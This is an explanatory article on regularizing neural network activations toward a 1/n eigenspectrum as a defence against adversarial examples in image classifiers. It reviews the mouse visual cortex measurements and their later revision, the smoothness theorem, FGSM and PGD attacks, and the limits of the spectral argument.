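# Regularizing network activations toward a 1/n eigenspectrum for adversarial robustness

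## Eigenspectra, power laws and adversarial examples

Regularizing activations toward a 1/n eigenspectrum is a method for training artificial neural networks that pushes their internal signals toward a statistical pattern found in the mouse brain. Stringer and colleagues reported in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019) that when mice looked at natural images, the activity of their visual neurons varied along a great many directions, and the variance along the nth strongest direction fell roughly as 1/n. Changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong answer, and copying this pattern from the mouse brain might make classifiers harder to fool.

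Regularizing a network's activations toward a 1/n eigenspectrum makes it somewhat more robust to adversarial attacks, at least on easy images. Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) did this with a training penalty in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, and their networks for reading handwritten digits withstood attacks better, without training on any attacked images. The gains fell far short of the best defences, and a penalty that shrinks the network's gradients worked better.

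### The spectrum of a layer

A layer of a network consists of units, which the literature often calls neurons, and each unit puts out one number, its activation, for every image. Show the layer N images and write the activations in a table A, with one row per image and one column per neuron. *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains* (2022) sets out the steps from there. Subtract from each column its own mean, so that every neuron averages zero, and call the result Â. Then multiply the table by itself:

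Σ = (1/N) ÂᵀÂ

The diagonal of the covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of each neuron over the images, and every other entry measures how much two neurons vary together. The 2022 paper drops the factor 1/N, which rescales all the eigenvalues equally and doesn't change the shape of the spectrum.

Suppose two neurons each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so they mostly move together. If we plot one neuron's activation against the other's, the images form a long thin cloud along the diagonal. The variance is 1.8 along the cloud and 0.2 across it. These variances are the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, and the two directions are its eigenvectors, or principal components. The total variance is still 2, but the eigenvalues divide it between the principal components instead of between the neurons.

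The same algebra applies to thousands of neurons, although the cloud can no longer be drawn. The matrix factors as Σ = VΛVᵀ, where the columns of V are the directions and the diagonal of Λ holds the variance along each direction. Sorted from largest to smallest, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃ ≥ …, these variances are the layer's eigenspectrum.

An eigenspectrum follows a power law when

λₙ = c · n^(−α)

for some constant c. The exponent α sets the rate of decay. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

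log λₙ = log c − α log n

which is the equation of a straight line in log n, with slope −α. That is why papers in this field plot eigenspectra on axes where each step multiplies by ten. At α = 1 the hundredth component has a tenth of the variance of the tenth component, and at α = 2 it has a hundredth. At α = 0 the line is flat, and all directions carry the same variance.

Researchers estimate the exponent of a real network by fitting such a line over a chosen range of ranks. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, showed each network 2,816 photographs and fitted ranks 10 to 999. *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* (2025), a study of human visual cortex, used ranks 10 to about 100 and gave the earlier ranks more weight. Each exponent describes only the range it was fitted over, so values from two papers may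 not be comparable.

A straight line on log-log axes is not remarkable in itself either. Nassar and colleagues saw no prior reason for a trained network's spectrum to follow a power law, but *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) reports a close fit in every layer tested, with R² of at least 0.97 over ranks 11 to 200. R² is a lenient test here, since most steadily falling curves look fairly straight on these axes. The exponents in that work varied from layer to layer, depending on the architecture and on training. The slope is therefore more important than the straightness of the line, both to explain in the mouse and to copy in a network.

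### What the exponent does to 1,000 dimensions

Take a layer of 1,000 neurons whose spectrum follows a perfect power law from the first component to the last. At α = 1 the variances are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1000. These add up to about 7.49, and the first ten add up to about 2.93, so ten directions out of a thousand hold 39% of the variance. The same sums for a flat spectrum and for α = 2 come out very differently:

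| Exponent α | Variance in the first ten components | Components needed for 90% of the variance | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 900 | 1,000 |
| 1 | about 39% | 473 | about 34 |
| 2 | about 94% | 6 | about 2.5 |

The last column is a common way to boil a spectrum down to one number of "effective" dimensions:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) describe the participation ratio as a soft count. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly D. Adding a tiny eigenvalue barely changes the ratio but increases the matrix's rank, which counts every nonzero eigenvalue, by one. At α = 1, the ratio is 7.49² divided by 1.64, or about 34.

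In the row for α = 1, the participation ratio gives 34 effective dimensions, while reaching 90% of the variance takes 473. The counts differ because the participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, which gives most of the weight to the largest ones and nearly erases the long tail of a 1/n spectrum. In that tail, ranks 11 to 100 hold 30% of the variance and ranks 101 to 1,000 hold another 31%, since each tenfold range of ranks holds about as much as the one before. At α = 2 the tail holds little variance, and at α = 0 all the eigenvalues are equal. Nassar and colleagues mark the 90% point on their plots, but what it means for a network to have a "higher effective dimension" depends on which count is used.

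Counts from real data also run low when there are too few images or neurons. Under some simplifying assumptions, Chun and colleagues showed that the naive participation ratio from P images and Q neurons obeys, on average,

1/(measured ratio) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/(true ratio)

With 100 images, 100 neurons and a true ratio of 100, the measured ratio is about 33. This underestimate is manageable in an artificial network, where the experimenter can read every neuron and choose how many images to show, but it is a serious problem in a brain.

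### Adversarial examples and how to find them

An adversarial example closely resembles an ordinary input, but a network classifies it differently. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, groups attackers by how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. White-box attacks require unrealistic access, but they are the harder test, and researchers use them to look for a defence's worst case.

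"Closely resembles" needs a number. Write the original image as x and the change as δ. The usual rule is the maximum-norm limit,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

which allows the attacker to alter every pixel at once but none by more than ε. (Some papers limit the Euclidean length of δ instead, and values of ε under the two rules do not convert into each other.) With pixel values between 0 and 1, a common budget for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is ε = 8/255, or about 0.03. For MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used 0.25, about eight times as much. They could justify it because MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, and people still read the digits after such a change.

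Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation for why such small changes matter, using a single unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs. An attacker who adds ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every pixel with a negative one raises the sum by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of pixels. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so if every weight has size 0.1 and ε is 0.1, the sum rises by 7.84. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and shifts the sum by about 0.28. Matching the signs of the weights therefore makes the shift 28 times as large, and this factor grows with the size of the image.

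The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, applies this recipe to a whole network. Let L be the loss, the number that training tries to make small, and y the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel brightens. FGSM keeps only the signs and takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this at ε = 0.25 on an MNIST network that normally got about 1% of digits wrong. It misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

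A network is not really linear, so the best direction at x may be a poor one a little further on. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, recomputes the gradient as it goes. The standard version, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the main tool of their experiments, repeats the step

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

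where η is a step size, usually well below ε. The projection Π takes any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value and puts it back at the limit. The attacker typically starts from a random point inside the limit, and may start again from several others.

The sign in these formulas moves every pixel by the full step, however small the gradient is. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) explains that this drives the pixels toward the edge of what ε allows. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) provides a clean comparison on small MNIST networks. One of its one-step attacks is FGSM. Another divides the gradient by its largest entry and multiplies by ε, so only the pixel with the steepest gradient moves the full distance. At the same nominal ε, an undefended network lost 23 percentage points of accuracy to FGSM and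 under 6 to the other attack.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, so a network that withstands PGD would withstand all such attacks. This conjecture is reasonable when the gradients are informative, but some defences succeed only by making the gradients useless to PGD, a defect known as gradient masking.

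### Robust accuracy and the usual defence

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under an attack of a given strength. Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the attack and ε. It can only err by overestimating robustness, which happens when the attack misses an adversarial example that exists.

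The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the training program attacks the current network at every step and then adjusts the network to give the correct labels for the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues express it as a contest over the network's parameters θ,

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

with the attack pushing the loss up and the training pushing it down.

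Adversarial training improves robustness but lowers accuracy on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues used the one-step version to cut the FGSM error on their MNIST network from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on images with random noise of size ε instead, the error was still 86.2%, as expected, because the effects of random signs tend to cancel. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected 98 defended CIFAR-10 models from a public leaderboard that tests each one with the same four attacks at ε = 8/255. They average 87.5% clean accuracy and 53.4% robust accuracy. The most robust model reaches 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% clean accuracy. Adversarial training is also slow, since every training step has to include an attack. A penalty that added some robustness without any attacks would be attractive even if it added less than adversarial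 training does.

### Other spectra with similar names

Papers on this topic also use "spectrum" in at least two other senses. One is the spectrum of a weight matrix, the table of connection strengths between two layers. Several training methods with "spectral" in their names limit this matrix's largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any input. The spectra of the weights and activations are related, but one does not determine the other. If a layer only multiplied its input s by a weight matrix W, the covariance of its output would be W Σₛ Wᵀ, where Σₛ is the covariance of the input, so different images can produce a different activation spectrum with the same weights.

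In the random-feature work of 2026, a layer with random weights received artificial data whose spectrum had an exponent of 1.31. The spectrum of the activations decayed at about the same rate, with or without a ReLU, the common operation that sets negative values to zero. In this case, the exponent came from the inputs rather than from training.

Images also have a spectrum. Any picture is a sum of striped patterns, from broad to very fine, and the fineness of the stripes is their spatial frequency. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) shows that the energy of natural images also falls roughly as a power law with spatial frequency. This power law is over the stripes in a picture, while the eigenspectrum's is over the directions in which a population of neurons varies. Kong and colleagues used photographs to measure their networks' eigenspectra and, in a separate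 experiment, used striped patches of varying fineness to find which spatial frequency each unit preferred.

The 1/n decay in the eigenspectrum of the mouse neurons persisted when Stringer and colleagues whitened the images before showing them to the mice. Whitening is a filtering step that removes the images' own power law, so the neurons' decay doesn't seem to be simply inherited from it.

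## What was measured in mouse visual cortex

The 1/n figure comes from seven recordings of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in awake mice by calcium imaging, in which a neuron glows more brightly when it is active. They showed each mouse about 2,800 natural images, then showed the same set again.

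The experimenters showed each image twice because a mouse's neurons never respond to the same image in exactly the same way. Much of the variance in their activity is unrelated to the images, and an ordinary eigenspectrum would mix it with the variance the images cause. In an artificial network, the same image normally produces the same activations every time, so all the variance in a layer comes from the images.

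### Removing the noise

Cross-validated principal component analysis (cvPCA) uses the second showing of the images to separate the response to the images (the signal) from everything else (the noise). F₁ and F₂ are the tables of responses from the two showings, with one row per image, one column per neuron, and each column's mean subtracted.

1. Find the principal components of F₁ in the usual way, ignoring F₂. Call the nth direction uₙ.
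2. Project both tables onto uₙ, so that each image has two scores, one from each showing.
3. Multiply each image's two scores together and average the products over all N images:

λ̂ₙ = (1/N) (F₁uₙ)ᵀ(F₂uₙ)

The signal is the same in both showings, so its product with itself averages to its variance. The noise is independent between showings, so the products that involve noise average to nearly zero. If the signal along some direction has variance 1 and the noise has variance 2, an ordinary variance calculation gives 3, while the average product gives about 1.

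Stringer and colleagues then fitted a straight line to components 11 to 500 on log-log axes. The exponent was 1.04 ± 0.02 over the seven recordings.

### Controls and simpler images

Besides the whitened images, Stringer and colleagues showed the mice localized images, which covered only part of the visual field, and sparse noise, which was made of scattered light and dark squares and had none of the structure of a photograph. The eigenspectrum still followed a power law in both cases, with an exponent of 1.13 for sparse noise.

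They then varied the stimulus dimension d, the number of parameters needed to describe the set of images. Their theorem requires a smooth code to have an exponent above 1 + 2/d, so image sets with a smaller d should produce steeper spectra.

| Images | Stimulus dimension d | Critical exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | very large | about 1 | 1.04 |
| Images with eight parameters | 8 | 1.25 | 1.49 |
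| Images with four parameters | 4 | 1.50 | 1.65 |
| Gratings (moving stripes) that differ only in direction | 1 | 3.00 | 3.51 |

All the measured exponents are above their critical values, and they rise as d falls. The theorem only sets a minimum, so a much steeper spectrum would also have agreed with it. The natural-image result attracted attention because it was almost exactly at the minimum, as if the mouse brain used as many dimensions as a smooth code allows. This interpretation depends on measuring the exponent precisely, while the results for simpler images leave more room for error.

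The grating result has since changed a little. According to *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (2026), the original data include only 32 gratings, which give at most 31 components to fit. Using more finely spaced gratings, a University College London group found that the eigenvalues decay as n⁻⁴ (*AI-discovered tuning equations explain high-dimensional population codes*, 2026). They trace this decay to the neurons' tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response against the direction of the stripes. An AI system for finding equations produced a curve with a sharp peak, close to exp(−|θ|), where θ is the angle from the neuron's preferred direction. The Fourier coefficients of such a curve fall roughly as 1/k², so the variances, which are their squares, fall as 1/k⁴. With smooth, bell-shaped curves, the eigenvalues would fall exponentially, faster than any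 power law. The exponent of 4 is still above the critical 3, even though the individual curves have a kink.

### How precise the exponent is

In *Bayesian interpolation for power laws in neural data analysis*, Davidovich and Roudi (2022) refitted the power law to the eigenvalues from the 2019 work under three alternative assumptions about the errors: that they have the same typical size for every eigenvalue, that they are equal on the logarithmic scale, or that they grow with rank on that scale. They found by reading the code that the third assumption is equivalent to the original fit.

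The average exponent was above 1 under all three assumptions, but individual recordings fell on both sides of 1. The estimates also depended heavily on the range of components fitted. Starting the fit at a different rank could change the exponent a lot, and including the components after the 500th raised it. When Davidovich and Roudi made artificial data with a true exponent of 0.96, some of the fits came out above 1. They concluded that the recordings aren't enough to determine whether the natural-image exponent is above or below the critical value. But for the eight-parameter images, every estimate was well above 1.25.

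Davidovich and Roudi accepted the eigenvalues and questioned only the line fitted to them. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Pospisil and Pillow, 2024) suggests that the eigenvalues themselves may be wrong.

### A spectrum with a bend

Multiplying the responses from two showings of the same images removes the noise from the variance along a given direction, but the first step of cvPCA finds the directions from a single noisy showing. As the number of images grows, these directions converge to the principal components of signal plus noise, which may differ from those of the signal alone.

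Suppose the signal of two neurons has variance 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, and that very strong noise lies along the diagonal between these axes. The first principal component of the noisy data then points along the diagonal, and the second is at right angles to it. The signal has variance 2.5 in both directions, so cvPCA gives a flat spectrum instead of 4 and 1. More images don't correct this, since they only make the estimates of the wrong directions more precise.

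Pospisil and Pillow checked how much this matters with simulated data that resembled the seven recordings but had a signal with a known exponent. cvPCA underestimated the exponent when signal and noise had the same principal components, and underestimated it more when their components were unrelated. Real neurons probably fall between these two cases.

Their own estimator, which they call MEME, never looks for directions. It relies on the moments of the eigenspectrum, which for K neurons are

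mₚ = (1/K) (λ₁ᵖ + λ₂ᵖ + … + λ_Kᵖ)

In the two-neuron example, the true eigenvalues 4 and 1 have a first moment of 2.5 and a second moment of 8.5. The flattened pair has the same first moment but a second moment of only 6.25, so the second moment distinguishes the two spectra.

Pospisil and Pillow make a crude covariance matrix from each image by multiplying the response in one showing by the response in the other. They estimate the pth moment by multiplying p of these matrices, each from a different image, and summing the diagonal of the product. Because the matrices are independent, their errors cancel on average. They then choose a formula for the spectrum and adjust it until its moments match about ten estimated ones, giving more weight to the more reliable moments.

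No single power law matched the moments of the mouse data. A broken power law fitted better in all seven recordings, with an exponent of about 0.5 over roughly the first ten components and about 1.2 after that. On the same recordings, cvPCA gave an average exponent of 1.01. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), the journal version, keeps the two exponents and calls the neural code "substantially lower-dimensional" than previous work had suggested.

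A calculation with 10,000 components and a bend at exactly the tenth shows where the two spectra differ:

| Components | Share of variance under 1/n | Share with exponents 0.5 and 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 30% | 30% |
| 11–100 | 23% | 34% |
| 101–1,000 | 23% | 22% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 24% | 14% |

The first ten components hold the same share of the variance in both columns, but the broken power law divides it more evenly, so the largest component has 6% of the total instead of 10%. The broken power law mainly shifts variance from the last 9,000 components to ranks 11 to 100.

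Whether this makes the code lower-dimensional depends on how dimensionality is measured. In Pospisil and Pillow's fits, it takes an average of 357 components to explain 75% of the variance, compared with 902 for a 1/n spectrum. But the participation ratio, which depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues, is 1.68 times higher than for a 1/n spectrum.

The evidence for a bend is stronger than the evidence for the value 1.2. In the calculation above, components after the hundredth hold 36% of the variance but contribute less than 1% of the second moment and even less of the higher moments. They therefore affect the fit almost entirely through the total variance, and the value 1.2 depends on assuming that the whole tail follows one power law.

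The original researchers do not appear to have published a reply. Two of them, Marius Pachitariu and Carsen Stringer, have since studied related spectra in *A critical initialization for biological neural networks* (Pachitariu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), but only for spontaneous activity, in mice sitting in complete darkness. The exponents were 0.7 to 0.85 in the cortex and 0.4 to 0.5 in part of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. The team also concluded that earlier estimates of 1 to 1.2 for spontaneous activity were too high because the method behind them was biased upward. That method was not cvPCA, which was biased downward in Pospisil and Pillow's simulations, so the correction doesn't settle the argument about natural images.

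### Monkeys and humans

Kong and colleagues applied cvPCA to existing recordings of 166 neurons in macaque V1 and again found an exponent close to 1. They cautioned that the estimate may not have converged with so few neurons, and called for larger recordings. Any bias in cvPCA would also affect their result, so it is weak support for an exponent of exactly 1.

*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2025) analysed brain scans of people who had each viewed about 10,000 natural scenes several times. The functional MRI scans tracked blood oxygen in blocks of tissue about 1.8 mm across, each containing a great many neurons. Gauthaman and colleagues found the directions using one set of images and measured the variance along them using others. The spectrum followed a power law over nearly four orders of magnitude of rank, with an exponent of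 about 1.6 that was very similar from person to person.

The exponent depends on the estimator, so that figure is not evidence that human spectra are steeper than mouse spectra. Gauthaman and colleagues warn against comparing their exponent directly with the 2019 value. They also found a similar decay in a frontal region outside the visual cortex, although the signal there was about ten times weaker, so the shape may not be specific to vision.

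### What the revision does to 1/n as a target

Researchers had two reasons to train networks toward 1/n. Mouse visual cortex seemed to have this spectrum, and according to the theorem, 1/n is roughly the slowest decay that a smooth code for natural images allows. Pospisil and Pillow's revision weakens the first reason. If they are right, a network that matched mouse visual cortex would have a spectrum that falls more slowly than 1/n over the first ten components and faster afterwards.

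The second reason doesn't depend on the mouse data. The theorem is about the far tail of the spectrum, so slow decay over the first ten components doesn't matter, and a tail exponent of 1.2 is above 1 + 2/d whenever d is more than 10. The mouse code would then meet the smoothness condition by a wider margin than it did at 1.04. But it would no longer be an example of a brain operating at the limit, which had been the best biological reason to think that operating there is beneficial.

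Pospisil and Pillow suggest that smoothness may not explain the mouse's spectrum at all. In an older theory of efficient coding, the best linear code spreads variance evenly when its inputs have little noise and concentrates it in fewer directions when they are noisy. Some combinations of noise in the images and in the neurons might therefore produce a bend in the spectrum.

The revised exponents also affect other theories built on an exponent of 1. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, calculated that the critical exponent is the best compromise between the information a code carries and the energy it uses. They also tested the broken power law and found that a code with slower decay still carries more information. But the optimum they calculated for natural images is close to 1, unlike either of the two revised exponents.

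## Why smooth codes need fast-decaying spectra, and what this implies for attacks

Stringer and colleagues proved in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* that a code can't be smooth if its eigenvalues decay too slowly. Training a network toward 1/n as a defence assumes that a network with the right decay will be smooth enough to resist attacks. That assumption is closer to the reverse of the theorem, and the theorem doesn't establish it.

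### The theorem

Take a code that turns an input s into the activations Φ(s) of infinitely many neurons, and suppose that d parameters describe the inputs. The gradient ∇Φ(s) lists how fast each neuron's activation changes as each parameter changes, and ‖∇Φ(s)‖² is the sum of the squares of all these slopes. In the form quoted by Schaeffer, Casademunt and Mudur, in *Towards Unifying Smooth Neural Codes with Adversarially Robust Representations*, a Harvard course project, the theorem amounts to this: if the average of ‖∇Φ(s)‖² over the inputs is finite, then

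λₙ · n^(1 + 2/d) → 0 as n → ∞

The eigenvalues must therefore eventually fall faster than n^(−(1 + 2/d)). If they fall more slowly, the average squared gradient is infinite. Researchers call such a code fractal, because two inputs can be extremely close and still produce clearly different activations.

Eigenvalues constrain slopes because a code's principal components are uncorrelated. Only a limited number of slowly varying patterns can be mutually uncorrelated, so later components must vary faster across the inputs. The number of waves over d parameters with frequency up to k grows as k^d, so the nth component needs a frequency of roughly n^(1/d). A wave's average squared slope is its variance times its squared frequency, so component n adds about λₙ · n^(2/d) to the code's total. If λₙ = n^(−α), the total is the sum of n^(2/d − α), which is finite only if α is greater than 1 + 2/d.

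The critical exponent for natural images is close to 1 (it is 1.1 when d = 20), but an exact 1/n spectrum still decays slightly too slowly at every finite d. Nassar and colleagues did not know d for handwritten digits and assumed it was large enough that the difference would not matter.

The condition also becomes less informative as d grows. Any code with finite total variance, however rough, already has eigenvalues that fall faster than 1/n, since otherwise their sum would be infinite. When d is very large, smoothness requires little more than that.

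### A code for one angle

The case d = 1 needs only basic calculus. Let the input be an angle θ, such as the direction of a grating, with all angles equally likely. For each frequency n = 1, 2, 3, … the code has two components:

n^(−α/2) cos nθ and n^(−α/2) sin nθ

Each has variance n^(−α)/2, so the eigenspectrum follows a power law with exponent α. Their derivatives with respect to θ are

−n^(1−α/2) sin nθ and n^(1−α/2) cos nθ

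Because sin² + cos² = 1, the squares of these two derivatives add up to n^(2−α) at every angle. The squared derivative of the whole code is then

S = 1^(2−α) + 2^(2−α) + 3^(2−α) + …

This sum is finite only if 2 − α < −1, which means α > 3. This agrees with the threshold 1 + 2/d for d = 1.

| Exponent α | Total variance | S with 1,000 frequencies | S with 1,000,000 frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
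| 2 | 1.64 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The three codes have similar total variances, but their activations change at very different rates as the grating turns. With 1,000 frequencies, a tiny turn moves the activations about 25 times as far at α = 2 as at α = 4. At the critical exponent of 3, the sum still grows without limit, but going from 1,000 frequencies to a million only roughly doubles it.

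### The argument from spectrum to robustness

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the 2019 work also raised the possibility that the bound explains why small changes to an image can fool artificial networks. Spelled out, the case for a 1/n target has four premises:

1. An attack works by turning a small change of the image into a large change of the network's activations.
2. A layer whose eigenspectrum decays more slowly than the critical rate responds steeply to small changes.
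3. A layer whose eigenspectrum decays faster than that responds smoothly, and so resists attacks.
4. Decay much faster than the critical rate loses detail about the image, so the best spectrum lies just past the limit.

Researchers still use this reasoning. In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025), conventional end-to-end training produced networks whose spectra had a bend, like the revised mouse spectrum. Past the bend, these spectra decayed more slowly than those of networks trained by a different method, and the paper attributes the conventional networks' weaker robustness to this slower decay. But two training methods can differ in many ways besides the spectrum, and the theorem alone can't support that explanation for a finite network.

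### Fast decay with a steep response

The third premise is the converse of the theorem. *The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) describes fast decay as a necessary condition for smoothness, but a code's spectrum can decay fast without the code being smooth.

A fast-decaying spectrum does not guarantee a smooth code. For any positive integer k, a code with just two components, cos kθ and sin kθ, has two eigenvalues of 1/2 and the rest zero, so its tail could not decay faster. But its squared derivative is k², so the code becomes less smooth as k grows. At k = 1, the activations go around a circle once as the grating turns through a full circle. At k = 1,000, they go around a thousand times, and turning the grating by 0.18 degrees sends them to the opposite side of the circle.

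The same thing can happen with a full power law. The code with α = 4 and 1,000 frequencies gives most of its variance to the slowest waves, and its squared derivative is 1.6. Reversing the assignment, so that the fastest wave gets the largest variance and the slowest gets the smallest, leaves the eigenspectrum unchanged but raises the squared derivative to about 1.08 million. An eigenspectrum gives each component's variance but not how quickly the component varies with the input. The theorem can therefore give only a lower bound on the slopes, which is the value they would have if variance decreased from the slowest pattern to the fastest.

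Multiplying every activation by 100 also leaves the exponent unchanged but makes every slope 100 times as steep. Schaeffer and colleagues found that eleven standard image classifiers, all of a kind known to be vulnerable to attacks, had spectra that decayed faster than the critical rate.

### Finite networks

The second premise is a correct reading of the theorem for infinitely many neurons, but a real layer has a finite number, and a finite network of smooth units is differentiable whatever its spectrum. In the one-angle example, S is finite for any finite number of frequencies, even at α = 0. ReLU networks have kinks, but the slopes on either side of a kink are finite. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore expected ordinary image classifiers to satisfy the bound trivially, and concluded that robustness would need another criterion as well.

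Nassar and colleagues acknowledged the problem but answered that, in other theoretical work, sufficiently wide networks already behave much like infinite ones. This is reasonable for the one-angle code, where 1,000 frequencies are enough to show a large difference in squared derivatives (1,000 versus 1.6). It is much less convincing for inputs with many dimensions, such as images.

Suppose the input consists of 100 independent angles instead of one. The code can now use 200 waves of frequency 1, the sine and cosine of each angle. Another 19,800 waves combine two angles, and each of these has a squared frequency of only 2. A layer with 1,000 components never has to use anything faster. The table gives the lowest average squared gradient that such a layer can have for each unit of total variance:

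| Exponent α | One angle | 100 angles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 84,000 | 1.8 |
| 1 | about 17,000 | 1.2 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.0 |

With one angle, the exponent makes an enormous difference to how smooth the code can be. With 100 angles, even a completely flat spectrum, which is the worst case in the infinite limit, allows a code nearly as smooth as one with α = 2. Real photographs also vary in many ways, though not as collections of independent angles, which makes many slow patterns available. For a layer of ordinary width, the theorem therefore gives little reason to think that a slowly decaying spectrum makes the layer steep, but the layer may be steep for other reasons.

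### Average slopes and worst cases

Even a direct measurement of the average squared gradient would not establish robustness. An attacker works on one input at a time, and the average can be low even if the gradient is large at some inputs. If the squared gradient is 1 at 99.99% of inputs and 10,000 at the rest, the average is only about 2. The one-angle code does not show this problem because its squared derivative is the same everywhere.

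Attacks also move the input to places where the slopes are different. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) compared slopes at ordinary MNIST digits and at digits altered by the DeepFool attack, using the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, which is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes of the network's outputs. In undefended networks, the average norm was significantly larger at the altered digits. After adversarial training, the two averages were almost equal, at 0.141 and 0.143. An eigenspectrum measured on clean images contains no information about the slopes at altered images.

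Direction matters as much as location. Let J be the table of slopes at one image with p pixels, and let the attacker change the image by a vector δ of Euclidean length ε. To a first approximation the activations move by Jδ. If δ points in a random direction, then on average

‖Jδ‖² = ε² ‖J‖² / p

where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared slopes. The worst direction can give as much as ε²‖J‖², which is p times the average. This happens when the layer is sensitive to a single direction and ignores all the others. If it is equally sensitive to every direction, the worst case and the average coincide. The theorem involves only the sum of the squared slopes, which can be identical in both cases.

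Whole classifiers usually resist random changes much better than adversarial ones. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the boundary between two classes is not too curved, a random change must be about √p times as long as the shortest adversarial change to alter the answer. For an MNIST digit, which has p = 784 input dimensions, the factor is 28, as in the single-unit example of Goodfellow and colleagues. Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can search only a random subset of directions. With 1% of the directions available, the shortest successful change was still only ten times as long as the shortest one overall. An earlier analysis, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), includes a linear classifier whose resistance to attacks stays constant as the number of input dimensions grows,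 while its resistance to random noise keeps improving. At 2,500 dimensions, its resistance to noise was at least 15 times its resistance to attacks.

A spectral penalty that reduced the average slope could therefore make a network much better at handling random noise but do little to protect it from attacks, so testing on noisy images can't replace testing with FGSM or PGD.

### What the later layers do with the activations

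The first premise leaves out the rest of the network. An attack succeeds if it changes the final answer, and large changes in a layer's activations are harmless if later layers discard them. In the one-angle code with α = 2 and 1,000 frequencies, the squared derivative is 1,000, but a readout that uses only the two components of frequency 1 has a squared derivative of 1.

Later layers can also undo a smooth code. If the next layer rescales all the components of the α = 4 code to equal size, the squared derivative rises from 1.6 to about 334 million. Nassar and colleagues noted that the theorem covers only the mapping from the input to one layer, so the layers in between would seem not to matter as long as the last hidden layer has the right spectrum. They tested this on handwritten digits, and in one type of network, correcting the spectrum of only the last hidden layer did not improve robustness.

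How much a good readout can recover from a rough code is the subject of *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*. Tatsukawa and Teramae took the one-angle code and added random noise in two places. Noise of size σ₁ shifts the angle before the neurons encode it, and independent noise of size σ₀ then shifts each neuron's activation. They calculated the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the activations determine the angle: its inverse is the smallest error variance that any unbiased estimate can have. For small noise, the result is

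I = S / (σ₀² + σ₁² S)

where S is the same sum of n^(2−α) as before. For an input with d parameters, the sum becomes that of n^(2/d − α), and σ₀² gains a factor that depends only on d.

As S grows, I rises, so fragility does not follow from steepness. With 1,000 frequencies and both noise sizes at 0.01, the formula gives I as about 6,220 at α = 4, 8,820 at α = 3 and 9,990 at α = 2. With infinitely many neurons, S is infinite at every exponent up to the critical one, and I stays constant at 1/σ₁², or 10,000. Only the noise in the input then limits I, and no readout could remove that noise.

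Tatsukawa and Teramae explain that slower decay adds variance to the high-frequency components but leaves the low-frequency ones intact, so a good decoder can still rely on those. They tested this by removing neurons from a maximum-likelihood decoder, which chooses the angle that makes the observed activations most probable. When they removed the high-frequency neurons first, the decoder's precision hardly changed until very few neurons were left. It fell much sooner when they removed the low-frequency neurons first.

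The calculation also changes the meaning of the fourth premise. Above the critical exponent, faster decay does lose information. Below it the information is constant, so there is no reason to prefer the critical exponent to any smaller one until Tatsukawa and Teramae subtract an energy cost:

J = I − γ · (1^(−α) + 2^(−α) + 3^(−α) + …)

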